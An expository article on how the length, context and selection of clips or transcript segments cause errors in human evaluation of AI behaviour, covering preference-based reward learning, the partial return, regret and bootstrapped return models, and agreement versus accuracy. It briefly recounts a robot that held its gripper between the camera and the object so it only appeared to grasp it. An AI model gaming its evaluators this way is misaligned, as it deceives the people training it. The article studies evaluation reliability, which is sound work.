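# How the Length and Selection of Segments Shape Errors in Human Evaluation

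## What an evaluator sees when an output is too long to judge whole

People judge the behaviour of AI systems to train them and to find out what they do well or badly. The behaviour is often too long to watch or read in full, so people judge part of it. For example, a simulated robot might spend three minutes clearing cups from a table. A program records the run and plays two seconds of it, a ninetieth of the run, to a person who says whether the robot did well. The arm may move smoothly towards a cup in those two seconds and knock it to the floor in the next two, which the person doesn't see.

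The two-second piece is a *segment*, or a *clip* when it is video, and the person who judges it is an *evaluator* (other writers say rater, labeler or annotator). Someone had chosen the segment's length before the evaluator started. A twenty-second clip would have included more of what matters, but it would also have required more attention and memory. Errors that arise because the evaluator has too much to follow or check in the time given are called *evaluator overload*.

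Somebody also decided how much context to show around the segment. They could have briefly shown the evaluator the table beforehand, or included a note that the robot had orders to leave the red cup alone. *Context truncation* means removing material that a correct judgment needs, and it can cause errors with a long segment as easily as with a short one. Somebody or something also chose these two seconds over the other eighty-nine pieces. This *selector* could be a random draw, a program that looks for doubtful cases, or an engineer who wants a good demonstration. The rule that the selector follows is called the *segment sampling*.

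The same choices arise with text, on a much larger scale. AI agents, language models that use tools and act over many steps, now produce transcripts hundreds of pages long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one AI research run of almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and points out that reviewers' time cannot grow to match such volumes. One response is to have a model select what reviewers look at. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failed web-search runs averaging 65,100 tokens each, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 first went through every run and proposed regions where the error might be. Human evaluators then checked each proposal and could move, relabel or reject it. They had access to the whole run, but the proposals directed them to particular regions first.

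### Learning a reward from comparisons

Much of the research on short segments comes from *preference-based reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more *reward*, a number it receives after each step. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces this number, but nobody knows quite what rule to write for a task like "clear the table carefully". The preference-based method replaces the written rule with people's choices between pairs of behaviours. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats it as one branch of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also uses scores, corrections and comments in ordinary language.

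The version that most later work builds on comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who used clips of one to two seconds. It has three steps:

1. The agent acts, and a program records what it does.
2. The program cuts two segments out of the recordings and shows them to an evaluator, who picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared. The program discards pairs of that last sort.
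3. The program fits a *reward model*, a neural network that assigns a number to every step, so that the segments people preferred get the higher totals.

The agent then trains on the reward model's scores, its behaviour changes, and the new behaviour supplies new segments. These steps run at the same time, so the agent never has to wait for a person. The method saves human effort because the reward model scores the large amount of behaviour that no human looks at. For the same reason, a mistake about two seconds of video affects how the reward model scores everything that resembles them.

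To fit the model, the program needs a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual rule starts from the *partial return* of a segment, which is the sum of the rewards earned inside it. For a segment $A$ with a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$,

$$R(A) = \sum_{t \in A} r_t .$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such sums into the probability that an evaluator prefers $A$ to $B$:

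$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(B) - R(A)}} .$$

Suppose the rewards in clip $A$'s four steps are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 3, and the rewards in clip $B$ add up to 2. Then $P(A \succ B) = 1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so an evaluator should pick $A$ roughly 73 times in 100. The probability depends only on the gap between the totals, so totals of 103 and 102 also give 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%.

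In training, the program works backwards from the evaluator's choices to the rewards. It starts with a guess at the rewards. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the program gave to the evaluator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picks $A$ and 1.31 if the evaluator picks $B$. The program adjusts the rewards until the total penalty over all comparisons stops falling.

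Partial return adds up the rewards within a segment and leaves out anything that happens before the first frame or after the last. Two clips with equal totals therefore count as equally good, even if one ends with a cup sliding off the tray. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object to partial return for this reason and propose scoring the quality of the decisions instead. Researchers still use comparisons of short segments, however. *PAWS* (2026), a training method, uses segments of fixed length because it is hard to get reliable preferences over long runs from people.

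### Four kinds of error

An evaluator may prefer clip $A$ but press the key for clip $B$ by mistake. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. Under that assumption, the 73% above drops to 71%, and the probability of choosing the better clip can't exceed 95%, however superior it is. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that uses simulated evaluators instead of people, gets a similar effect by flipping a fixed share of the simulated answers.

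Unlike slips, errors from missing evidence depend on how the segment was cut, and an evaluator can make them even after watching a clip carefully many times. Knox and colleagues draw a car speeding towards a brick wall in a clip that ends just before the crash. Beside it they draw a second car that escapes a crash with a scrape, which its clip includes. The first car therefore has the higher partial return, even though it is about to crash. The camera's view can also hide evidence. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) mentions a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

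An evaluator can also overlook evidence inside the segment. For example, a glass may tip over in the corner of the picture during the first half-second, while she is watching the gripper. Lee and colleagues model one version of this problem, in which the end of a clip outweighs its beginning. Their short-sighted simulated evaluator multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end, so an event ten steps before the last counts for about a third of its proper weight. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people with limited time and attention may take in only part of the evidence, even when all of it is on the screen. Overlooked evidence has the same effect on the reward model as missing evidence. The remedies differ, though, because a slower replay may reveal the glass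 but cannot show events outside the segment.

Finally, an evaluator can judge every segment correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the whole output, because the segments do not represent it. The robot breaks one cup in three minutes, but all five clips the evaluator sees show it carrying cups safely. This can happen by chance. If the breakage fits inside one of the ninety clips, a random draw of five has only a one-in-eighteen chance of including it. A person with a stake in the result, or a program that fails to detect breakages, can leave that clip out every time.

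### What more evaluators can repair

The standard remedy for unreliable judgments is to collect more of them, but how well this works depends on the type of error. Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that a majority vote becomes more reliable as judges are added, provided that each judge is right more often than not and the judges' errors are independent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). Slips fit both conditions well. If each evaluator picks the better clip 80% of the time and slips are the only source of error, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%.

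Missing evidence breaks the independence condition because all the evaluators see the same clip, and if it misleads one, it will probably mislead the others. Dietrich and List (2004) show in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If one clip in ten would mislead even an ideal observer, the majority of a thousand evaluators will still misjudge one in ten.

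Adding evaluators only sometimes helps when the evidence is visible but easy to overlook. If each evaluator has a 40% chance of noticing the tipped glass, independently of the others, a majority vote lowers the chance of catching it, because most people miss it. A majority of three notices the glass 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%. If a single report is enough to send the clip back for a second look, five evaluators catch the glass 92% of the time, but they also raise more false alarms. This improvement depends on evaluators missing the glass independently. When something in the clip draws everyone's attention to the gripper, extra evaluators mostly miss the glass too.

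Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give an equation that helps to keep these cases apart. They write the label that person $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ an error that comes from the item itself, $\rho_i$ the person's stable bias and $\sigma_{ijt}$ passing noise such as tiredness. Averaging over many people shrinks the noise. It also shrinks the personal biases, provided that they point in different directions, which they may not if one company recruited everybody from the same pool. The item's own error $\beta_j$ is the same for everyone and survives any amount of averaging. A clip that stops before the crash adds to $\beta_j$.

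The equation leaves out the error from unrepresentative segments. Even if every evaluator reports $\mu_j$ exactly, the result can be wrong because the chosen segments differ from the rest of the run. Judging more segments reduces this error if they are selected fairly, but it takes time that could be spent having more evaluators judge each segment. With ninety viewings, eighteen evaluators can judge each of five clips, which almost eliminates the error from slips but will probably miss the broken cup. If the viewings are instead spread over all ninety clips, with one evaluator for each, someone will see the broken cup but may press the wrong key.

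### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers who collect human judgments usually report *inter-annotator agreement*, a measure of how closely different evaluators' judgments of the same items match. They report it largely because they can measure it without reference answers. Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that the evaluators are producing the reference answers themselves, so there is no earlier set to check them against, and consistency has to stand in for correctness.

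The raw percentage of matching answers can flatter. If two evaluators each mark 95% of clips as fine, at random and without looking, they will agree on 90.5% of them. The usual coefficients therefore subtract the agreement $A_e$ that chance would produce from the agreement $A_o$ actually observed, and divide by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} .$$

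A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Computational linguists commonly ask for 0.8.

Evaluators can agree perfectly and still be wrong. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) points out that two observers of the same event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Two observers of the same badly cut clip can both be wrong even without a shared prejudice. If the clip ends before a car crashes, five careful evaluators may all call the driving fine. Agreement can also be low when the majority answer is usually right. Two evaluators who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on only 68% of clips. If the two possible answers are equally common, that gives a $\kappa$ of 0.36, which many projects would reject, although a majority of five such evaluators is right 94% of the time.

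Agreement also depends on which items go into the test. Artstein imagines two people guessing the weights of elephants and mice. Within each species their guesses match no better than chance, but across both species together they agree almost perfectly, because both know that elephants are heavier. In the same way, a test filled with flawless runs and obvious failures can produce high agreement among evaluators who cannot tell a decent run from a mediocre one.

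*Accuracy* is the share of judgments that match the true answer, so measuring it requires a true answer from somewhere other than the evaluators under test. A simulator can supply one, as in B-Pref, where the program has the real reward for every step and can count each wrong choice. Researchers can also plant a known mistake in a text and see who finds it, or pay someone to watch all three minutes and count the broken cups. Which choices count as wrong still depends on the question. An evaluator who prefers the car that escaped the crash has made an error if the question is which clip has the higher partial return, but not if it is which car was driven better.

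All of this is hard for a transcript of 13 million tokens. Pilditch and colleagues build software that lets several language models label an agent's activities, and they warn that agreement among the models does not make the labels valid. Checking validity requires comparing the labels with the truth, which in practice usually means the validated judgment of a human expert, who may not have read the whole transcript either.

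## One- to two-second clips in Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tried their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The robots were jointed figures in a physics simulator, such as the one-legged Hopper, which had to move to the right. Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds and Atari clips 1.7 seconds. Most of the evaluators were contractors who knew nothing about the method. They averaged three to five seconds per answer. Evaluators made 700 comparisons for each robot task, which took under an hour, and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took about five hours.

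Under the instructions, evaluators had to pick the clip in which better things happened and count only what they saw. In the Atari games, they also had to ignore how the player had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. An evaluator who prefers a clip of a car about to hit a wall has therefore made no mistake. Her answer may also do no harm, because other clips will include crashes, and if evaluators mark those down, the reward model learns that crashes are bad. The agent trains on long runs, so it can learn that driving at walls leads to crashes. But this only works if people ignore what they expect to happen next, which is hard to do.

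Evaluators also got some context from playing the Atari games. They had to play a game for five minutes before judging it, because it's hard to tell from short clips what a game is about.

Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with *synthetic labels* to see how much was lost by relying on people. For these labels, a program always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On most robot tasks, a human comparison was between 50% and 100% as useful as a synthetic one. On Atari, 5,500 human comparisons often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Evaluators' errors may explain part of that gap, but so may disagreements between contractors and their uneven pace of work. The reward model treats 10% of answers as random, but the researchers assumed that figure rather than measuring it, so it doesn't help to separate these causes.

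### Help per clip and help per frame

Christiano and colleagues report their findings on clip length in one paragraph of their paper. A comparison between longer clips helped the reward model significantly more than a comparison between shorter ones, but significantly less per frame of video.

A likely reason is that an answer contains very little information, however long the clips are. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, put the information in a two-way choice at one bit. The choice shows the program which clip had the higher total but not which moments made the difference. With longer clips, that one answer covers more of the robot's behaviour but gives less information about each step.

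People needed a while just to understand the situation in short clips, while for longer clips, evaluation time grew roughly linearly with clip length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which this linear relationship held.

To illustrate the logic of the rule, suppose that an evaluator has one hour. She needs three seconds to make sense of a pair of clips if each lasts 1.5 seconds or less, and twice the length of one clip if they are longer.

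| Length of each clip (invented) | Time per answer | Answers in an hour | Video judged, counting both clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 s | 1,200 | 20 min |
| 1.5 s | 3 s | 1,200 | 60 min |
| 3 s | 6 s | 600 | 60 min |
| 6 s | 12 s | 300 | 60 min |

With 1.5-second clips instead of 0.5-second ones, the evaluator gives just as many answers in an hour, and each one helps more because the clips are longer. Going from 1.5 to 3 seconds halves the number of answers while the amount of video stays the same. Longer clips help less per frame, so an hour of her answers improves the reward model less. The best length is 1.5 seconds, where the time per answer starts to grow in proportion to clip length.

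The conclusion depends on exactly how her time grows with clip length. Suppose she instead needs three seconds to get her bearings, plus one second for each second of clip. With 1.5-second clips, she gives 800 answers covering 40 minutes of video. With six-second clips, she gives 400 answers covering 80 minutes. Her time per answer still grows linearly, but it's no longer obvious which length is better. Deciding requires a formula for how much is learned from each answer, such as the one in *SP3O* (2026). The rule also leaves out accuracy. If three-second clips prevented many mistakes, they could be worth the extra time.

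It's hard to know how far to trust these findings because Christiano and colleagues give no table or curve for them and don't report which lengths they tried, how many people they timed or how they measured help. They do report collecting about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had asked people to judge whole runs, in less than ten times the human time, so each short comparison took less than a tenth as long. The tasks also differed, so length may not account for all of the time saved.

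### Single frames and Qbert

Christiano and colleagues plotted results for only one change in clip length. On the robot tasks, they replaced each clip with a single frame and trained on 700 comparisons, averaging over five runs. Performance was much worse, and they concluded that matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. They left out the Atari games because the reward model for those games needs several consecutive frames.

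All the labels in this experiment were synthetic, so nobody had to interpret a frame. The experiment therefore shows that a label for a single frame gives the reward model less information than a label for a clip, even when every label is correct. Human evaluators would probably have done even worse with single frames. For the simulated robot Cheetah, for example, they had to prefer whichever clip showed faster movement to the right, and a still frame doesn't show speed.

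The failure on the game Qbert has more to do with the human evaluators. The player must change the colour of blocks by jumping on them, without falling off the side or running into enemies. With human comparisons, the agent never learned to get past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and difficult to evaluate. With synthetic labels, the agent learned slowly but eventually did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. This fits their explanation, since the clips evidently contained enough information when the labels came from the true reward.

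But Qbert, like every other task, had only one run with human feedback, while the synthetic results are averages over three runs for Atari and five for the robots. A second group of contractors might have got the agent past the first level. The obvious test is to give evaluators longer clips of Qbert and see whether the agent improves, but Christiano and colleagues don't report doing this.

### Clip lengths in later studies

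Researchers haven't settled on a standard length since. In a 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues called the choice challenging and suggested letting evaluators adjust the length or having the agent adapt it. Recent studies instead fix the length or an upper limit in advance, at widely varying values. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) had people compare segments of three actions in a simple delivery game. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) used 4 steps in one set of experiments and 64 in another, both with synthetic labels. These counts don't translate directly into viewing time, because 1.5 seconds in the 2017 robot tasks could be anything from 15 to 60 steps.

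Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate single clips of simulated robots. For Hopper, whose runs can last 1,000 steps, they limited clips to 200 steps because they had found 50 too short to judge the behaviour properly, and because much longer clips tend to make it harder for a program to learn the reward. People could replay a clip as often as they liked or skip it. Those who filled in a workload survey gave an average of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, so there was little sign of overload at this length. The researchers didn't report how many errors people made at 50 steps and at 200.

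Their clips also stopped early if the robot fell over. Short clips therefore tended to show bad behaviour, and an evaluator could have learned to mark them down without watching closely. Christiano and colleagues had removed such endings from their tasks because the endings gave the agent information about the goal.

Other researchers show people the whole run. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons between complete trips by a simulated off-road robot, with the same start, goal and obstacles for both trips in a pair. The evaluator chose one trip and ticked reasons such as a shorter path or safe clearance. Showing the complete trip avoids cutting the video just before a collision, but the video can still lack evidence the evaluator needs. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*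 (2026), people rated 257 clips of whole episodes. When the task was for a robot arm to touch a person with a tool, they rated task completion higher than the benchmark's own scores. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool made contact.

No published experiment seems to have counted real evaluators' errors as they judged the same AI behaviour at several clip lengths. Knox and colleagues varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps, but with synthetic labels. Longer segments improved learning in some of their tests and made no difference in others. Experiments with people are rare in this field, which may partly explain the gap. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 that found researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed methods on people other than themselves.

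In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) labelled pairs of 1.5-second clips themselves and checked their answers against the true reward. They made more mistakes when the two clips had similar returns. Longer clips might reduce these mistakes. If one robot earns 0.5 more reward per second than another, the gap between their partial returns is 0.75 after 1.5 seconds and 2 after four seconds. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an evaluator should pick the better robot 68% of the time with the shorter clips and 88% with the longer ones. Mu and colleagues used only one length, so we can't tell from their data whether people improve as the formula predicts.

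Studies of other material support Christiano and colleagues' 2017 remark that people need time to understand even a short clip, but cast some doubt on the rest of their account of answering time. *PREFAB* (2026) describes a tool with which people label their own emotions clip by clip. The clips last at least five seconds, partly because people usually take one to three seconds to label an emotion after noticing it. Participants who saw no preview of the context found reacting to very short clips "stressful" and "fatiguing". However, if the clips add up to more than about half of the original task, previewing can take more time than the clips save.

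They also found that evaluation time grows with length once clips are long enough, but this may depend on whether people watch to the end. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), evaluators compared pieces of music and could answer whenever they liked. The correlation between a piece's length and the time people spent listening was only 0.279, so length accounted for about 8% of the variation in listening time. Evaluators gave most answers before the piece ended. If people treat robot videos the same way, they may miss a crash even when a longer clip includes it.

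### Interfaces that mark the differences

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether an interface could help people notice more in longer videos. The videos, up to eight seconds long, showed a simulated robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. In a preliminary study with 12 people, one participant missed a minor collision between the can and the table, and another called the work "incredibly tedious".

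In the main experiment, 42 people each judged 105 different pairs of videos. Half used a plain interface that showed the two videos side by side. The other half also had buttons that jumped to important moments, such as collisions or the release of the can, and charts of whichever measurement was most unusual in each run. Their program started with pairs that covered very different behaviours and gave them feedback as they worked.

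Both interfaces repeated ten earlier pairs to check whether people would give the same answer again. They did so 79% of the time with the plain interface and 89% with the new one. People took longer with the new interface, averaging 1,877 seconds instead of 1,350, or about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. Both groups rated their likelihood of having overlooked important details at about 4 out of 7 on average. In interviews, 14 of the 21 people with the plain interface said they had neglected contact force, which the videos don't show. The new interface displayed such measurements, giving people evidence they couldn't get by watching the videos more carefully.

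Lyu and colleagues measured only consistency, so it is unclear whether people's judgments became more accurate. The robot also succeeded in every video, so the experiment couldn't show whether the interface helps people notice a failed run. After each repeated pair, the new interface praised people who had been consistent and suggested a break to those who hadn't, and this feedback may explain some of the improvement. Lyu and colleagues didn't test the changes separately, so we can't tell how much the marked moments contributed. The charts could also raise consistency without improving judgment, since they draw attention to the most unusual measurement, which may not be the most important one.

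Aids of this kind become harder to avoid as videos get longer. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests whether AI models can judge answers to questions about very long videos, and also had people judge some of the same answers. Three people compared each pair of answers. A language model picked out the relevant moments so that nobody had to watch everything, and the interface underlined the differences between the two answers. The evaluators agreed well (coefficient 0.781), and 93% of their choices matched the answer the researchers intended to be better. This suggests that the selected moments usually contained what people needed. But the study had no comparison group without the aids, and if the model left out an important moment, all three evaluators could easily have missed it.

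## Clips from a delivery game that stop before the outcome

Christiano and colleagues told evaluators to judge only what they saw in a clip, and their formula assumes that evaluators always did. But people who watch a car speed towards a wall tend to think about the crash, even if the clip ends before it. Knox and colleagues showed people very short clips from a game to test whether they judged only what was in the clip or also what could happen next. They had designed the game, so they could calculate both the rewards inside each clip and the best that could happen after it.

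### The game and its evaluators

A yellow delivery van drives around a town of 10 by 10 squares, one square at a time. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares hold a coin, which adds 1 point, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. The coins never run out, but a coin can at best cancel the point lost for the move, so the van gains nothing by circling. If the van drives into a house or off the map, it stays where it is and still loses the points for a move.

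Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and described the game's rewards to them as dollars. People read the rules, drove the van around practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and played the real map twice. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. The clips lasted three moves, or fewer if the van reached the destination or hit a sheep.

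Bad driving is easy to spot in the game, but the best route from most squares is hard to find. Of the 143 people who took part, the researchers removed 58 who did badly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences about 1,245 different pairs of clips. The results therefore describe people who understood the game well, about a third of those who took part.

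### Regret and bootstrapped return

A rule that takes the future into account needs a number for what the van can still achieve. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward it can collect from position $s$ onwards if it drives perfectly. If a clip $A$ starts at $s_0$ and ends at $s_T$, its *regret* is the amount of reward that the driving in the clip threw away:

$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0) - \left[ R(A) + V^*(s_T) \right],$$

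where $R(A)$ is the partial return. Perfect driving has a regret of zero, and any wasted move makes the regret positive. This version of the formula suits games in which the same move always has the same result. Where luck plays a part, Knox and colleagues compare each action with the best action on average, so buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

The probability of a choice has the same form as before, except that less regret is better:

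$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\text{regret}(A) - \text{regret}(B)}} .$$

Marklund and Van Roy propose a different quantity, the *bootstrapped return*. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, define it as

$$R(A) + V(s_T) .$$

The $V$ has no star because it is the evaluator's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The formula also leaves out the clip's starting position.

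To compare the three rules, suppose the van starts five moves from its destination, each move gives a reward of −1, and arriving adds nothing. The start then has a value of −5. The van drives two squares towards the destination in clip $A$ and two squares away from it in clip $B$.

| | Clip $A$ | Clip $B$ | Probability of choosing $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the end position | −3 | −7 | |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
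| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return, with correct estimates | −5 | −9 | 98% |

Partial return gives even odds because each clip contains two moves with a reward of −1 each. Regret and bootstrapped return both give $A$ a probability of about 98%. They agree because the clips start from the same square, but they can differ when the starting squares do. For example, if one van drives perfectly from a far corner while another starts beside the destination and wastes a move, the distant van has less regret but the nearby one has the higher bootstrapped return.

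Partial return can be badly wrong about the car that has not yet hit the wall. Suppose that car starts the clip with time to brake, a state worth 0, and ends it unable to avoid a crash, a state worth −100. It loses nothing during the clip. The other car starts unable to avoid a scrape, a state worth −1, loses 1 in the scrape, and ends up safe. Partial return implies a 73% chance that an evaluator prefers the car about to crash. Regret implies that evaluators should almost never prefer it, because its regret is 100 and the other car's is 0.

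### How well each rule predicted the choices

Knox and colleagues gave each rule the game's true rewards and measured its average penalty on held-out human answers, calculating the penalty as one does when training a reward model. Always guessing 50% gives a penalty of 0.693, compared with 0.620 for partial return and 0.573 for regret.

Regret clearly predicted people's answers better than partial return did, but neither rule predicted them well. Regret's penalty of 0.573 corresponds to giving people's answers a probability of roughly 56% on average, compared with 54% for partial return. The researchers chose many of the pairs because the two rules favoured different clips. This is a sensible way to tell the rules apart, but regret's advantage might be smaller for pairs drawn at random.

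A more direct test compared pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

The researchers also fitted a flexible rule that could give any weight to each of the value of the start, the rewards inside the clip and the value of the end. This rule's penalty was 0.548.

| Rule | Weight on the start | Weight on rewards in the clip | Weight on the end |
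|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the van's prospects after the clip almost as much weight as the rewards they saw in it. They gave its starting position about half the weight that regret requires, so their judgments fell midway between regret and bootstrapped return.

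### Mistakes and misread answers

An evaluator who prefers clip $A$, where the van drives towards its destination, has judged the driving correctly. But a program that models her choice with partial return can fit it only by giving the moves in $A$ higher rewards than those in clip $B$, even though the moves in both clips have the same reward. She considered what would happen after the clips ended, and the program attributed her preference to the moves she was shown. If both clips had continued to the destination, the extra moves in $B$ would have counted in its total.

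More evaluators can outvote one who makes a slip, and better training or a longer clip may correct a wrong forecast, such as thinking that a road is open when a house blocks it. But when the program misreads a correct judgment, more evaluators or more careful ones will keep giving the same answer, so the formula or the question has to change.

Researchers who check people's answers against the rewards inside the clips can easily count a sound judgment as a mistake. Mu and colleagues found more mistakes when two clips had similar returns. Some of those answers may have been sound judgments about what would happen after the clips ended, which matters most when the returns are close.

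Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed share of random answers to each rule, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, but they estimated the share from the data. The penalties stayed the same to three decimal places, so random slips don't seem to explain why people depart from partial return.

### Pairs that rescued partial return

The researchers next learned rewards from the preferences and worked out the best driving under those rewards. They scored that driving on a scale where random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1. With the 1,437 preferences from the first of two collection stages, the program that fitted regret scored 0.999, while the program that fitted partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving.

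Partial return failed so badly because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how it compares clips of the same length. Suppose each move has a reward of −1, and a program adds 2 to the reward for every step, so that each move has a reward of +1 instead. The totals of two three-move clips both rise by 6, so the gap between them stays the same and both versions of the reward fit the preferences equally well. But the van hurries to its destination under the original reward and drives around forever under the new one.

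The second stage was meant only to help partial return. It included pairs in which only one van reached an ending, and pairs in which both did but after different numbers of moves. The program counted everything after an ending as zero, so these pairs could show whether an extra move was penalized or rewarded. With all 1,812 preferences, both programs learned to drive nearly perfectly. With only about 18 to 90, regret still succeeded more often. When the researchers removed only the pairs with early endings, the score for partial return fell back to −12.7, so its success in this experiment depended on which pairs were included.

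Knox and colleagues also proved a more general result about *identifiability*, meaning whether unlimited answers would be enough to recover the right behaviour. They assume that evaluators follow a given rule and compare every possible pair of clips. If the rule is regret, any reward function that fits the answers perfectly leads to the same best behaviour as the true one, because the clips with no regret rank highest and show which moves are best.

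Knox and colleagues proved that partial return can fail in three situations. The first is a game whose runs vary in length, where the added constant causes trouble. The second is a clip of a single step, which gives no information about how heavily to discount later rewards. The third is an evaluator who always chooses the higher total. For example, suppose that a van can either crash, which loses 10 points and ends the game, or take a two-move detour. The detour is better if each of its moves loses 2 points and worse if each loses 6. An evaluator who compares single moves by partial return prefers a detour move to the crash in both cases, so her answers can't show which plan is better. Two-move clips would solve the problem in this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar one for any fixed clip length.

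These proofs concern how informative people's answers would be if they followed each rule exactly. The fitted weights suggest that they follow neither.

### A wrong belief about the map

Regret also has a weakness, because it assumes that the evaluator knows what good driving looks like. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot on a small grid. The evaluator wants it to reach a treasure quickly, and there is a penalty of 1 for each step. In one clip the robot takes a single step to the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure on the right. The left edge is a dead end, but the evaluator wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. She therefore prefers the first clip.

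When a program fits regret using the correct map, moving left counts as a good decision only if there is a large reward at the left edge. The program therefore infers such a reward, treating the evaluator's belief as her goal, and a robot trained on the result goes to the left edge and misses the treasure.

With bootstrapped return, the program learns two functions, the reward $r$ and the evaluator's forecast $V$. It can separate them because the reward counts everywhere the robot goes in a clip, and the forecast only where the clip ends. Clips that pass through the left edge and end elsewhere show that the edge itself gives no reward. The program then discards the forecast and trains the robot on the reward, using the correct map.

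Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions:

- **Goals:** some reward function captures the evaluator's preferences between endless futures, including gambles between them.
- **Beliefs:** she imagines what will follow each clip using one fixed picture of how the robot behaves and how the world works, and she prefers the clip whose imagined future she likes better. Her picture may be wrong, but it must imply that the clip has only a passing effect. In the long run, the robot spends the same share of its time in each position, wherever the clip left it.

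Under these assumptions, some pair of functions $(r, V)$ reproduces all her preferences between clips, and the reward $r$ in any such pair ranks endless futures as she does. Her beliefs affect $r$ only by adding the same constant to every step, which doesn't change the ranking when every future is endless.

The belief assumption is demanding because it requires the evaluator to expect the clip to have only a passing effect. A person who thinks that one wrong turn will wreck the robot for good violates it, although adding imaginary states to the model can accommodate some of these cases. Marklund and Van Roy also assume that the evaluator sees the robot's true state and doesn't revise her beliefs about the world as she watches, so the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object would cause errors in their method too.

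They tested the method on two simulated evaluators who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. The program recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected, for a map a quarter of the size. The program had to learn a separate reward for every square, and one that learned about general features such as brick roads could need fewer comparisons. It also learned faster when both clips in a pair ended on the same square, because the forecasts then cancelled out.

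No real people took part, so the dispute with Knox and colleagues depends on how people judge clips. If they judge by bootstrapped return, only a program that fits bootstrapped return is sure to recover their goals. If they judge by regret and misunderstand the map, Marklund and Van Roy find that none of the three rules reliably recovers their goals. People's judgments in the delivery game fell between bootstrapped return and regret, but they had just learned the map, so their choices don't show what happens when beliefs are badly wrong. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting position to their formula to cover the intermediate cases, but they don't prove that their theorem still holds with it.

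### Means treated as ends

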